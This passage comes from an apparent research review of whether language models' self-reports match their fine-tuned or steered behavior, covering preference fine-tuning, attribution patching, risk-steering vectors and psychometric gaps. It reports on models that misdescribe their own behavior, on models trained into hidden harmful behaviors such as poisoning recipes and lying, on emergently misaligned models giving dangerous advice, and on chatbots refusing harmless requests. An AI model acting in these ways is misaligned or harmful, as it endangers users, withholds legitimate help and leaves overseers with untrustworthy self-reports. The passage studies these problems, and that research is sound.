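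The improvement also carried over to preferences the models had not been trained to have. The experimenters had the models make choices for 100 new agents, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would pick, so that the choices reflected only what each model already assumed about the character. Training on reports for the original agents raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is useful for getting accurate reports, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The models' assumptions about Jean Valjean come from common knowledge, which could guide the reports directly, and training may have taught the models to turn that knowledge into numbers.

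Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. They couldn't look inside GPT-4o to find out, because OpenAI has not released its weights.

### Good choices came before accurate reports

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. They trained low-rank adapters on every layer of five models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, again using the choices of 100 characters. They tracked decision performance, which is the correlation between the weights behind the model's choices and the target weights, and faithfulness, which is the correlation between the weights behind its choices and the weights it reported.

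All five models learned to choose well, with decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest showed any sign of learning to report the new preferences. Its faithfulness began at a moderate level, collapsed early in training, and then started to recover. The collapse probably occurred because the model's choices changed and its reports didn't. Common sense guided both before training, but reports based on it no longer matched the choices once those followed random weights.

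To get a clearer recovery, the experimenters tried 15 combinations of training settings on the 32B model and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. This produced the main result:

| | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model had learned most of what it needed to choose like these characters, but its reports contained little of what it had learned. Its slightly worse choices at that step can't explain the low faithfulness, because its faithfulness would have been 0.82 if it had reported the target weights exactly.

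Each step used 32 choices, so Qwen had trained on about 320 choices per character by step 1,000 and about 960 by step 3,000. GPT-4o saw only 50 choices per agent, three times each, and its reports were better than Qwen's were at step 1,000. The comparison is rough because the two studies average their correlations differently, but the task doesn't seem to require such a long delay.

Atkinson and colleagues ran 15 training configurations on two models from Google's Gemma-4 family. Some runs of the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters, ended with both good choices and accurate reports, and the two improved together. In the other runs that learned to choose well, faithfulness stayed at 0.3 or below. So a model in either family can fail to report what it has learned, but only Qwen failed for a long period and then recovered.

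The delay also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning first, but the experimenters had turned this off. When they turned it on for testing, without changing the training, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout and the early collapse disappeared. At step 1,000 the model couldn't state its preferences accurately when it had to answer immediately, but in this single run it came much closer by reasoning first. It may have worked through a few imagined choices and inferred the weights from them, as an outside observer could.

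*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports a similar gap between action and self-report in a model trained on a different kind of behavior. Fine-tuning the model to leave certain ingredients out of its recipes raised its compliance from 4 to 90 percent, but its score for listing these constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. When the model was asked in another way, its statements about what it avoids were more accurate than a probe, a simple classifier trained on its activations. The paper concludes that the model had trouble listing its constraints but had not lost all access to them.

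### Where the model stores its preferences

To find out what changed inside Qwen between steps 1,000 and 3,000, Atkinson and colleagues first looked at where in the network the preferences were. The 32B model has 64 layers, each with its own part of the adapter. They removed these parts one after another, starting from the bottom of the network in one test and from the top in another. This removed only what fine-tuning had added and left the original model intact. For each checkpoint, they noted the layer at which choices and reports had lost half of their correlation with the target weights.

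This point came five or six layers earlier in the model that reported accurately, so the information about preferences seems to have moved toward the input between the two checkpoints. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough that the machinery it already has for putting things into words can use it. A preference stored too late can still affect which letter the model picks, but few layers remain to turn it into a description.

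The two checkpoints also differ by 2,000 steps of training, which may have changed many other things. A test on the 14B model addresses this by controlling where training can store the preferences. With an adapter on all 40 layers, the model learned to choose but not to report. The experimenters then trained adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers and froze the rest. With the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became markedly more accurate and the choices remained good, with decision performance of at least 0.75.

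A smaller adapter might produce better reports regardless of which layers it is in, so the experimenters also tried training only the later layers. Faithfulness was negative when they froze the first 5, 10 or 15 layers, and about zero when they froze the first 20 or more. Storing the preferences in early layers therefore seems to help cause accurate reports. This is the best evidence for the early-layer hypothesis, because the training data were the same in every run and only the location of the trainable layers differed.

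The Gemma results support this too. The 31B model that reported accurately also stored its preferences in earlier layers than the one that didn't, even though its reports did not lag behind its choices. So where a model stores its preferences may matter in more cases than the delay does.

The hypothesis could also explain why all-layer adapters on Gemma 3 failed most questions about hidden cities and functions, a failure that Wang and colleagues suspected was due to overfitting. Those adapters may have stored part of what they learned in late layers, where the model could use it to give distances but not to answer other questions.

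### Facts that arrive too late

Research on ordinary facts gives independent reason to think that the layer matters. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) finetuned the open model OLMo-7b on two kinds of made-up facts. The first kind was about where someone lives, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". To name the language spoken in John Doe's city, the model has to recall the new fact first and then look up Tokyo's language. The second kind was about who runs a city, such as "John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo". To name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple, the model has to work out that the temple is in Tokyo before it recalls the new fact.

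The experimenters trained some models with the first 24 layers frozen and others with the last 8 frozen. They measured where the right answer ranked among the possible answers, with 0 for the top. Both versions recalled the new facts perfectly, but they differed in what they could do with them:

| Layers that training could change | Recalling the new fact | Language in John Doe's city | Mayor of the temple's city |
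|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers only | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Early and middle layers only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

For comparison, the original model's average ranks on the two kinds of question were 9.25 and 9.50. A fact in the late layers arrives too late for the model to look up anything else about Tokyo. A fact in the earlier layers arrives in time, but the model has trouble using it as the last step of a chain.

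Reporting a preference resembles answering the question about John Doe's language if the model has to recall the preference and then convert it into a number. This is only an analogy, because to make a choice the model also has to combine the weights with the options' values before it can pick a letter. But it shows that two models can learn the same fact equally well and still differ in which questions they can use it to answer.

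Feng and colleagues also propose that the machinery for using stored facts forms in the model's original training, when the model trains on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. The model can predict the text by memorizing the consequence or by deriving it from the stored fact, and deriving it will also work for facts the model learns later. They tested this with invented relations, in which "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that trained on the consequences before the facts learned all the sentences, but they were much worse at drawing the same kind of consequence from new facts. If self-reports use this kind of machinery, fine-tuning only has to store the preference in a place and form that the machinery already reads.

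What a model can do with a fact depends on the form in which it holds the fact, as well as on the layer. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, distinguish "active" facts, which a model can build on, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. In one test, they assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, fine-tuned models on examples such as Paris and "crab", and checked whether the models would also match Munich with "crab". They ran tests like this one for 70 relations in eleven models. Success depended strongly on whether a linear classifier could read the original fact, such as the city's continent, from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. It remained at 0.70 or higher after controlling for how well the model could recall the facts, the size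 of each relation, and how common its subjects were. Mehri and Schütze studied facts the models already knew, so their result doesn't show what happened in Qwen, but it does show that good performance on one task is a poor guide to what else a model can do with the same information.

### How attribution patching works

The layer tests show roughly where the preferences are, but not whether the model uses the same parts of the adapter for choosing and for reporting. Atkinson and colleagues tested this by scoring every part of an adapter on both tasks.

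The standard way to measure how much a component matters is activation patching. A researcher runs the model, replaces the component's activation with the one from another run, and measures how much the output changes. This tests cause and effect directly, but it takes a separate run for each component, and a large model has a great many. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If $M(a)$ is some measure of the output when the component's activation is $a$, and patching would change the activation by $\delta$, then

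$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the change in output for a small change in the activation, and multiplying it by $\delta$ estimates the effect of the whole change. *AtP* (2024) explains that two ordinary runs of the model and one gradient calculation are enough to score every component on a pair of prompts.

The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly. Suppose that $M(a) = a^2$ and that patching raises $a$ from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, but the gradient at the starting point is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in real models arises in later components, as they respond to the change. A researcher therefore can't spot an unreliable score by examining only the component being scored.

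A common remedy, called integrated gradients, is to calculate the gradient at several points along the way and average the results. In the example, the gradients at 0.25 and 0.75 are 0.5 and 1.5, and their average gives the correct answer of 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten such points. Atkinson and colleagues used seven, in the following procedure:

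1. Run the model on a choice prompt with the adapter fully on, and record the probabilities it gives to the possible answers.
2. Turn the whole adapter down to a fraction of its strength, and measure how far the probabilities move from the recorded ones.
3. For each number that the adapter adds to the model's activations, calculate the gradient of this distance and multiply it by the number. The product estimates how much that number helps to restore the full adapter's answer.
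4. Repeat this at seven strengths between off and on, and average the results. Then average over 50 prompts.
5. Do the same with report prompts, using the probabilities of the digits in the reported weights.

The result is two long lists of scores for each adapter, one for choosing and one for reporting. Atkinson and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the lists, which they call attribution similarity, to measure how much the two tasks depend on the same parts of the adapter.

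### Do choices and reports use the same weights?

A fair comparison requires models that choose equally well but differ in how accurately they report their preferences. To make such models, the experimenters froze the two Qwen checkpoints, from steps 1,000 and 3,000, and trained small new adapters on top. Each adapter learned the preferences of one character that neither checkpoint had seen. They trained the adapters in pairs that shared the same character, data, settings and starting point, and differed only in the underlying checkpoint.

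The experimenters kept a pair only if both models had decision performance of at least 0.9 and nearly always gave reports in the right format. Faithfulness also had to be below 0.3 for the model on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for the model on the late checkpoint. This left 32 pairs.

Attribution similarity averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't, a difference of 0.26 (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The selection of pairs doesn't account for this, since a repeat with ten unselected pairs gave a difference of 0.21. The difference was at most 0.10 when gradients were averaged over one to three points, but between 0.26 and 0.31 with four or more.

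The experimenters also added up the scores within each layer. In the accurate reporters, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both reports and choices. In the inaccurate reporters, it mattered most at layer 38 for reports but at layer 49 for choices. The groups therefore differed in where the adapter most affected choices.

Because attribution scores are only estimates, the experimenters checked them with direct interventions. An adapter changes 448 of the model's weight matrices, seven in each layer. They ranked these by their scores on one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. The fraction of the adapter's effect that this recovered was

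$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(f \,\|\, f_k)}{D_{\text{KL}}(f \,\|\, f_0)},$$

where $f$ stands for the model's predictions with the full adapter, $f_k$ for those with $k$ matrices switched on, and $f_0$ for those with none. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The fraction is 0 if the chosen matrices do nothing and 1 if they reproduce the full adapter's predictions.

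Recovering a given fraction took 8 to 12 times as many matrices in the inaccurate reporters as in the accurate ones. Even randomly chosen matrices recovered more in the accurate reporters. This test is stronger evidence than the similarity scores because it shows that matrices important for choosing can by themselves produce part of the change in the report, and that matrices important for reporting can do the same for choices.

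However, the 32 pairs are not independent tests, because all the accurate reporters were built on one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on another, and both checkpoints come from a single training run. Anything else that changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000 could also have affected how the new adapters store a preference.

A further analysis avoids this problem by comparing characters within one model. At step 1,000, Qwen reported some characters' preferences much better than others'. If accurate reports come from shared weights, the characters it reported better should have higher attribution similarity. They did, but the correlation across 100 characters was only 0.197 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375), so similarity accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in faithfulness within this model. Atkinson and colleagues call this "a sign of life rather than a standalone finding",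 which seems right.

The similarity score is also not enough to tell whether any one model's report is reliable. Scores varied widely among the accurate reporters, with a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.10 among the others. If scores in both groups were normally distributed, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as good evidence of accurate reporting but a low one as weak evidence against it, because a model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but ungrounded.

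### One variable that forms late?

At step 1,000, Qwen made good choices but its reports were nearly useless. This counts against the simplest shared-latent account, in which a single variable drives both choices and reports from the start. The 14B model provides even clearer evidence, because with an adapter on all its layers it never learned to report accurately. Training can evidently teach a model a behavior in a form it can't put directly into words.

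But fully separate learning doesn't explain the accurate reports at step 3,000, since training on choices gives no signal to a component that affects only reports. The reports improved in models whose choices and reports had come to depend on more of the same weights. We would expect this if training reaches the reports only through parts of the network that affect both.

The results are consistent with a shared variable that forms late, or in some models never forms, but they don't establish that it is a single variable. An attribution similarity of 0.34 is far from complete overlap, and the same weight matrix can carry several kinds of information. The tests also can't distinguish a shared variable from run-time introspection, because a report based on the process of choosing would also depend on many of the same weights.

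No one has explained why the preferences move to earlier layers. Nothing in the training directly rewards the move. The run with the clearest recovery used weight decay, which shrinks weights and might favor storing a preference once instead of several times. But the original 32B run also began to recover without weight decay, so weight decay can't be necessary. Atkinson and colleagues compare the delay to grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. But in grokking the network improves late on the task it was trained on, whereas Qwen improved late on a task it never practiced.

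The smaller models' results don't fit either account neatly. The 4B and 8B models ended training with clearly negative faithfulness, meaning that an attribute they favored in their choices tended to get a low weight in their reports. If the reports had no connection to the learned preferences, the correlation should be about zero, so a negative one suggests that training did affect the reports, but in the wrong direction. Adapters on the later layers of the 14B model had the same effect. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that preferences stored in late layers distort the reports, and that the smaller models store them only there. If so, late storage skews a report as well as keeping the preference out of it, and a developer couldn't assume that an inaccurate report is merely uninformative.

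### A character's preferences or the model's own?

In both studies, the model reported what it would prefer as a character, Macbeth or Prometheus. This avoids its habit of denying that it has preferences, but it also gives the model a name under which to store them, much as the code name "City 50337" gives it a name under which to store facts about a city. The model may be learning something closer to a fact about Prometheus than a fact about itself.

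A name could also help explain why early storage matters. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two ways for a fine-tuned model to retrieve a new fact about a person. It can add the fact to its activations while processing the person's name, or recall it at the last token, just before answering. A preference that the model attaches to the name "Prometheus" in the early layers would be available to all later processing, for both choices and reports. If the model instead recalls the preference only at the last token of a choice prompt, it might never retrieve it when writing a report. Atkinson and colleagues summed their scores over all tokens, so their results don't show which happened.

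The gambling model has no character's name to look up, and its training has to change how it answers as itself. The team that ran the GPT-4o experiment has since run versions without characters, in which the model chose for itself, and found similar results. So the ability to report random weights doesn't depend on playing a role. No one has yet tested whether accurate reports about the model itself also require early storage and shared weights.

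## Can behavior and self-report be moved separately inside a model?

Models not trained to have a particular preference usually describe their own behavior poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave the models a 300-item questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers revealed five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras also collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of those replies for the same traits. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and these ratings was only 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

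Noise in the ratings can't explain such a low figure, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. People agreed most about guardedness, but their ratings of it had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance.

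Earlier studies had found similar gaps with human personality questionnaires. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those matched the direction found in people, where chance would give 50 percent. Prompting a model to be agreeable strongly raised the agreeableness it reported but barely changed how often it gave in to a user's opinion. Contreras still found a gap with the new items, which were written to rule out the explanation that human traits don't fit language models.

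### When self-reports do predict behavior

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* describes conditions under which the gap narrows. The study covered 11 models and replaced broad personality questions with questions about a specific task, such as whether the model intends to play a certain card game cautiously. In some runs the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, and in others they were in separate ones. The table gives the average correlation, within each model, between its answers and its behavior:

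| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded confidence in its answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to the user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Personality questions predicted none of these behaviors, even within one conversation. Specific questions did better, but partly because the questionnaire itself influenced the behavior. When the experimenters moved it to a separate conversation, the models still reported much the same willingness to give in to users, but how often they actually gave in was unrelated to how often they had given in before the move.

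In the bottom row, the more firmly a model said it meant to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were, even when the two were measured in separate conversations. The paper infers that both come from the models' training. If so, a self-report can be reliably wrong even though it shares an origin with the behavior it describes.

### Why the gap doesn't reveal its cause

A low correlation may look like evidence that behavior and self-report have separate causes, but a shared variable can produce one too. Suppose that a model's self-report is $R = T + U$ and its behavior is $B = T + V$. Here $T$ is a disposition that affects both, and $U$ and $V$ are unrelated influences that vary equally between models. The correlation is then

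$$\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(U)}.$$

If $U$ and $V$ each have ten times the variance of $T$, the correlation is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is what Contreras found. Every model in this example has a shared variable, but the other influences vary so much more that the correlation is still low. Developers train most chatbots to present themselves as helpful assistants, and this habit could be one such influence on self-reports. Parallel learning can also produce a high correlation, so finding one wouldn't show that the models have a shared variable.

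Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, list three possible explanations for the observed gap between self-report and behavior. The model may compute the two from different internal representations, or use one representation in two different ways. The gap may also come from how the model is tested, if a questionnaire and a task put it in different internal states.

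Some evidence suggests that the way a model is questioned affects what it reports. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked the values of eight open models by their questionnaire answers and by the probabilities they gave to various replies to everyday requests. The rankings from two versions of the same questionnaire had an average rank correlation of 0.74, but each correlated at only about 0.3 with the ranking from everyday replies. Questionnaire items tend to make it obvious which trait they measure, so a model can give consistent and socially desirable answers. When the experimenters reworded the items to make the trait less obvious, the answers became less consistent.

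### The same push on behavior and self-report

Kocielnik and colleagues used steering to get around this problem. They added the same vector, at comparable strength, while a model filled in a questionnaire and while it performed a task, so the internal change was the same even though the prompts differed. If one variable controlled both the questionnaire answers and the task behavior, a vector that changed this variable should change both.

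They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. None of them had any special training on risk. Two games from psychology measured risk-taking:

- In the Columbia Card Task, the model faces 32 cards and knows how many of them are loss cards. Each safe card earns points, and a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model says in advance how many cards it would turn.
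- In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. The model says in advance how many times it would pump.

For the card game, the score was

$$\log P(k > 16) - \log P(k \le 16),$$

where $k$ is the number of cards and $P$ is the probability the model gives to each answer. The balloon score worked the same way but is less trustworthy, because the models rarely answered with a bare number and the score used only about 4 percent of their total probability.

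The experimenters measured self-reports with two questionnaires designed for people. One covers the "Big Five" personality traits and never mentions risk. They combined its scores according to the typical profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be outgoing and open to experience but less anxious, less agreeable and less conscientious than other people. The other questionnaire, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races.

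#### Nine ways to build a vector

A vector's effect might depend on how the experimenters build it, so they used nine methods. Five started from descriptions of people. For example, they recorded a model's activations on descriptions of someone who goes skydiving without hesitation, and subtracted its activations on descriptions of someone who avoids dangerous sports. Two of the five used descriptions that covered only personality and never mentioned risk.

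Two methods used the model's own choices instead of descriptions. The experimenters showed the model many versions of a game and sorted them by how many cards or pumps it tended to choose. The vector captured the difference between the model's activations on the high-choice and low-choice versions. The last two methods contrasted game instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible" with instructions to be cautious.

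The experimenters added each vector to several middle layers in one run and subtracted it in another. They took the difference between the two scores as the vector's effect. To judge its size, they did the same with eight random vectors per model and expressed every effect in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average effect.

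#### What the vectors changed

The table counts combinations of one method, one model, and one game or questionnaire. When a vector was built on a game, the behavioral effects are for that game.

| Source of the vector | Behavior: effects that counted | Behavior: median effect | Self-report: effects that counted | Self-report: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people | 0 of 40 | 0.7 (risk), 0.4 (personality) | 31 of 40 | 6.6 (risk), 8.9 (personality) |
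| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 33.4 (DOSPERT), 6.9 (Big Five) |

A vector built from descriptions of risk-takers could make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without making it take more risks. A vector built from the model's own choices changed its choices a lot but hardly changed its self-description. Only the vectors built from instructions regularly affected both.

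Stronger steering didn't change this pattern. The description vectors' average effect on behavior never rose above 1.3 at strengths up to eight times the standard. The choice vectors' effect on behavior grew until the answers approached the limits of the games, but their effect on self-reports stayed small.

The experimenters also put the same descriptions and instructions into the prompt. A prompt typically moved the model about 11 times as far as a vector at standard strength, but descriptions of people still mainly changed the questionnaire answers, so weak steering alone does not explain why they had little effect on behavior. With suitable steering, the experimenters could also make a model report a greater appetite for risk while taking less risk, or the reverse.

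### What the vectors have in common

The instruction vectors moved both outputs, which could mean that they represent a shared variable. But an instruction to flip many cards could also work simply by making larger numbers more likely. To test this, the experimenters built 12 more vectors for surface cues. One was the difference between "Always turn over many cards" and the same sentence with "few". Others represented large numbers in general, the format of rating scales, or agreement with questionnaire items.

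The vector for turning over many cards shifted behavior in the card game about one and a half times as much as the vector from the full instruction to take maximum risks. A vector that changed only the nouns and kept the number the same had no effect.

The experimenters then removed the surface cues from the other vectors. If $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions to be removed, the edited vector is

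$$x' = x - \sum_i (x \cdot q_i)\, q_i.$$

Each term subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along one of these directions. After this subtraction, the instruction vectors kept 32 percent of their effect on behavior, or 14 percent when averaged another way. The remaining effect on behavior was no longer clearly larger than that of random vectors at any strength. The instruction vectors kept more of their effect on self-reports, about 65 percent. The choice vectors kept 74 percent of their effect on behavior.

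Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that most of the instruction vectors' behavioral effect was a shortcut through wording. That conclusion is probably right, but their test may be too strict. In the card game, turning over more cards is taking more risk, so removing "many cards" also removes part of what the instruction was supposed to convey. They acknowledge that such cues may be part of the intended strategy.

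They used the same kind of removal to test whether the vectors that change behavior and those that change self-reports share anything. The two kinds pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but a small shared component could still produce most of their effect. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.31 to some direction loses only 5 percent of its length when that direction is removed, and one removal that shortened the instruction vectors by 5 percent reduced their effect by 59 percent.

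So the experimenters removed from each vector everything it shared with the groups of vectors for the other output:

| Vector and effect | Effect that remained |
|---|---|
| Instruction vectors, on behavior | 97 percent |
| Choice vectors, on behavior | 92 percent |
| Instruction vectors, on self-report | 102 percent |

This is good evidence that the vectors don't work through a common component at the point where the experimenters add them, but it doesn't rule out a small overlap. In the toy model of partial sharing, a cosine similarity of 0.28 would also leave 92 percent of the behavioral effect, and that overlap would be enough to move a report in the right direction.

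### Shared processing later in the network

Two vectors can point in unrelated directions where they enter the network and still depend on the same later processing. To test for such shared processing, the experimenters applied the same formula to the model's activations at every layer and token, so that nothing along the removed directions could reach the output.

Removing the choice vectors' directions from the activations weakened the instruction vectors much more, leaving them with only 29 percent of their effect on self-reports. This seems to be what a shared variable would produce, since changing a self-report would also require the directions that control choices. Kocielnik and colleagues report this result but don't interpret it.

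Another of their tests suggests that the shared processing could have more to do with producing an answer on a scale than with an appetite for risk. Removing the 12 surface cues from the activations almost completely stopped every kind of vector from changing self-reports, while removing 12 random directions made almost no difference. The surface cues include large numbers and agreement with rated statements, which a model may need to turn any vector's effect into a higher or lower rating. Removing them also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have damaged the model's ability to give ratings.

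### Why did one vector move both outputs in Gemma?

These results seem to contradict the experiments on Gemma, in which a single vector trained on risky choices also made the model describe itself as risk-seeking. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, and neither team tested those differences one at a time.

#### How general was the vector?

The most likely reason is that the choice vectors were too narrow. A choice vector built on one game kept only 7 percent of its effect when applied to the other. If a vector for taking risks in the card game barely affects how a model plays the balloon game, it is unlikely to affect how the model describes its character.

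The way the experimenters made these vectors may explain this. They compared versions of a game in which the model chose a high number of cards with versions in which it chose a low number, and the versions differed in their odds and stakes. A sensible player turns more cards when fewer of them are loss cards. The vector may therefore represent something like "the odds are good here", which would lead the model to turn more cards without increasing its preference for risk. There would then be no reason to expect its questionnaire answers to change.

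The vector for Gemma had to fit many different gambles. A preference for the larger prize could have helped it do so, but the variety of questions left fewer shortcuts than a single game would.

Another experiment on Gemma falls somewhere in between. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. After each choice, the model compared the gamble it had chosen with a new one, and the accumulated choices showed how strongly it preferred each kind of gamble. They then used regression to find a direction in the activations that predicted these preferences.

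Steering along this direction changed the model's choices between other gambles, such as an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Zhu and colleagues report that it also changed the model's ratings of how risky events such as cheating on an exam are, and the text it wrote about risk. The effect transferred more than that of the choice vectors in the two games. But rating how dangerous something is differs from describing one's own attitude to danger. Steering also worked best at layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings, which doesn't suggest that a single variable controls both.

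One result from this study is consistent with the findings in the other four models. A vector made by subtracting activations on safety words from activations on risk words had little effect on Gemma's choices. A model may use one concept of risk to understand words and a different one to make choices.

#### What did the questions ask?

The self-reports also measured different things. Bozoukov and colleagues asked Gemma directly whether it prefers risk or safety. The Big Five questionnaire has items on traits such as being talkative or tending to worry, and research on people links those traits to risk-taking. A model could become much more willing to gamble without becoming more talkative.

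DOSPERT is closer, but it covers five areas of life, including health and ethics, and a model can come to favor lotteries without also favoring skydiving. The instruction vectors moved DOSPERT about five times as far as the Big Five score, so the choice of questionnaire clearly matters. But it can't be the whole explanation, because DOSPERT has several items about gambling and the choice vectors still had little effect on it.

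Similarly, the card game may measure how someone plays cards more than how they feel about risk in general. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but risk games agreed only weakly with one another and with the questionnaires.

#### Does fine-tuning create the connection?

No one had trained a disposition into any of the four steered models. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this matters because fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen a connection between behavior and self-report that is weak in the original model.

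This is plausible for ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and could change how later layers respond to a risk variable. But it can't explain the vectors that Wang and colleagues trained directly, because Gemma's weights stayed frozen and each vector could only use a connection that Gemma already had. Either that connection was stronger in Gemma than in the other four models, or the other four had directions that affect both outputs but none of the nine methods found them.

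The second possibility seems more likely, given how narrow the choice vectors were.

Fine-tuning a behavior into a model also doesn't guarantee that a vector for the behavior will change the self-report. Kutsyk and Zieliński took the change that fine-tuning had made to a model's activations on ordinary prompts and added it again while the model answered questions about itself. For a model whose hidden behavior involved Germany's imperial and Nazi past, this raised the share of questions on which the model correctly described the behavior by 25 percentage points. The share didn't improve for a model that added poison to fish recipes or for one that told obvious lies.

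The steering results indicate that the models have some directions that affect only choices and others that affect only self-reports. Changes in a model's risk-taking, or in what it says about risk, therefore don't all pass through one general variable. But training on choices alone changed Gemma's self-report, so that training must have found a direction that affects both, at least in part. The gambling model could still have a shared variable, but the steering results make it less safe to assume that any given training will use one.

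The paper's suggestion that fine-tuning strengthens the connection between behavior and self-report would be easy to test. An experimenter could build a choice vector, measure how far it moves an ordinary model's self-reports, then fine-tune that model on varied gambles and apply the same vector again. If the suggestion is right, the vector should move the self-reports further after fine-tuning, even though nobody trained the model to describe itself.

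## Do self-reports keep up when further training changes the behavior?

Retraining a model to correct its behavior also tests whether its self-report depends on the same internal variable as the behavior. If it does, a model that gambles and is retrained to be careful should also stop describing itself as risk-seeking. If the report lags behind the behavior, stays the same, or changes while the behavior doesn't, the result is harder to explain with a single variable, provided the measurements of behavior and report are both sensitive enough.

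### Making harmful models harmless again

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it harmful in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, published in February 2026, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff produced emergent misalignment in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then tried to reverse it. They trained one copy of each model on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. To realign each copy, they trained it again on the same kind of data, but with right answers or secure code. With the three originals, this made 15 models.

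To measure harm, they used 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 rate them, and counted only the worst. They also asked the models in four ways whether they were harmless or harmful. In one indirect test, they told the model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, then checked which language it used.

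Both scores run from 0 to 1. The original models scored at most 0.08 for measured harm and 0.06 for self-rated harm. The table shows the scores before and after realignment:

| Model and harmful training data | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.17 |
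| GPT-4.1, code | 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.59 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.27 → 0.31 |

All six harmful models rated themselves as more harmful than the original models rated themselves. The full-size models' self-ratings fell again when their behavior improved. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harm was 0.79.

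Vaugrante and colleagues attribute the high correlations among their measures to "a shared underlying alignment state". But training that changed behavior and self-ratings separately would also produce a high correlation. They acknowledge that they didn't examine the models' internals, and that calling itself misaligned may be just another behavior a model learns in training.

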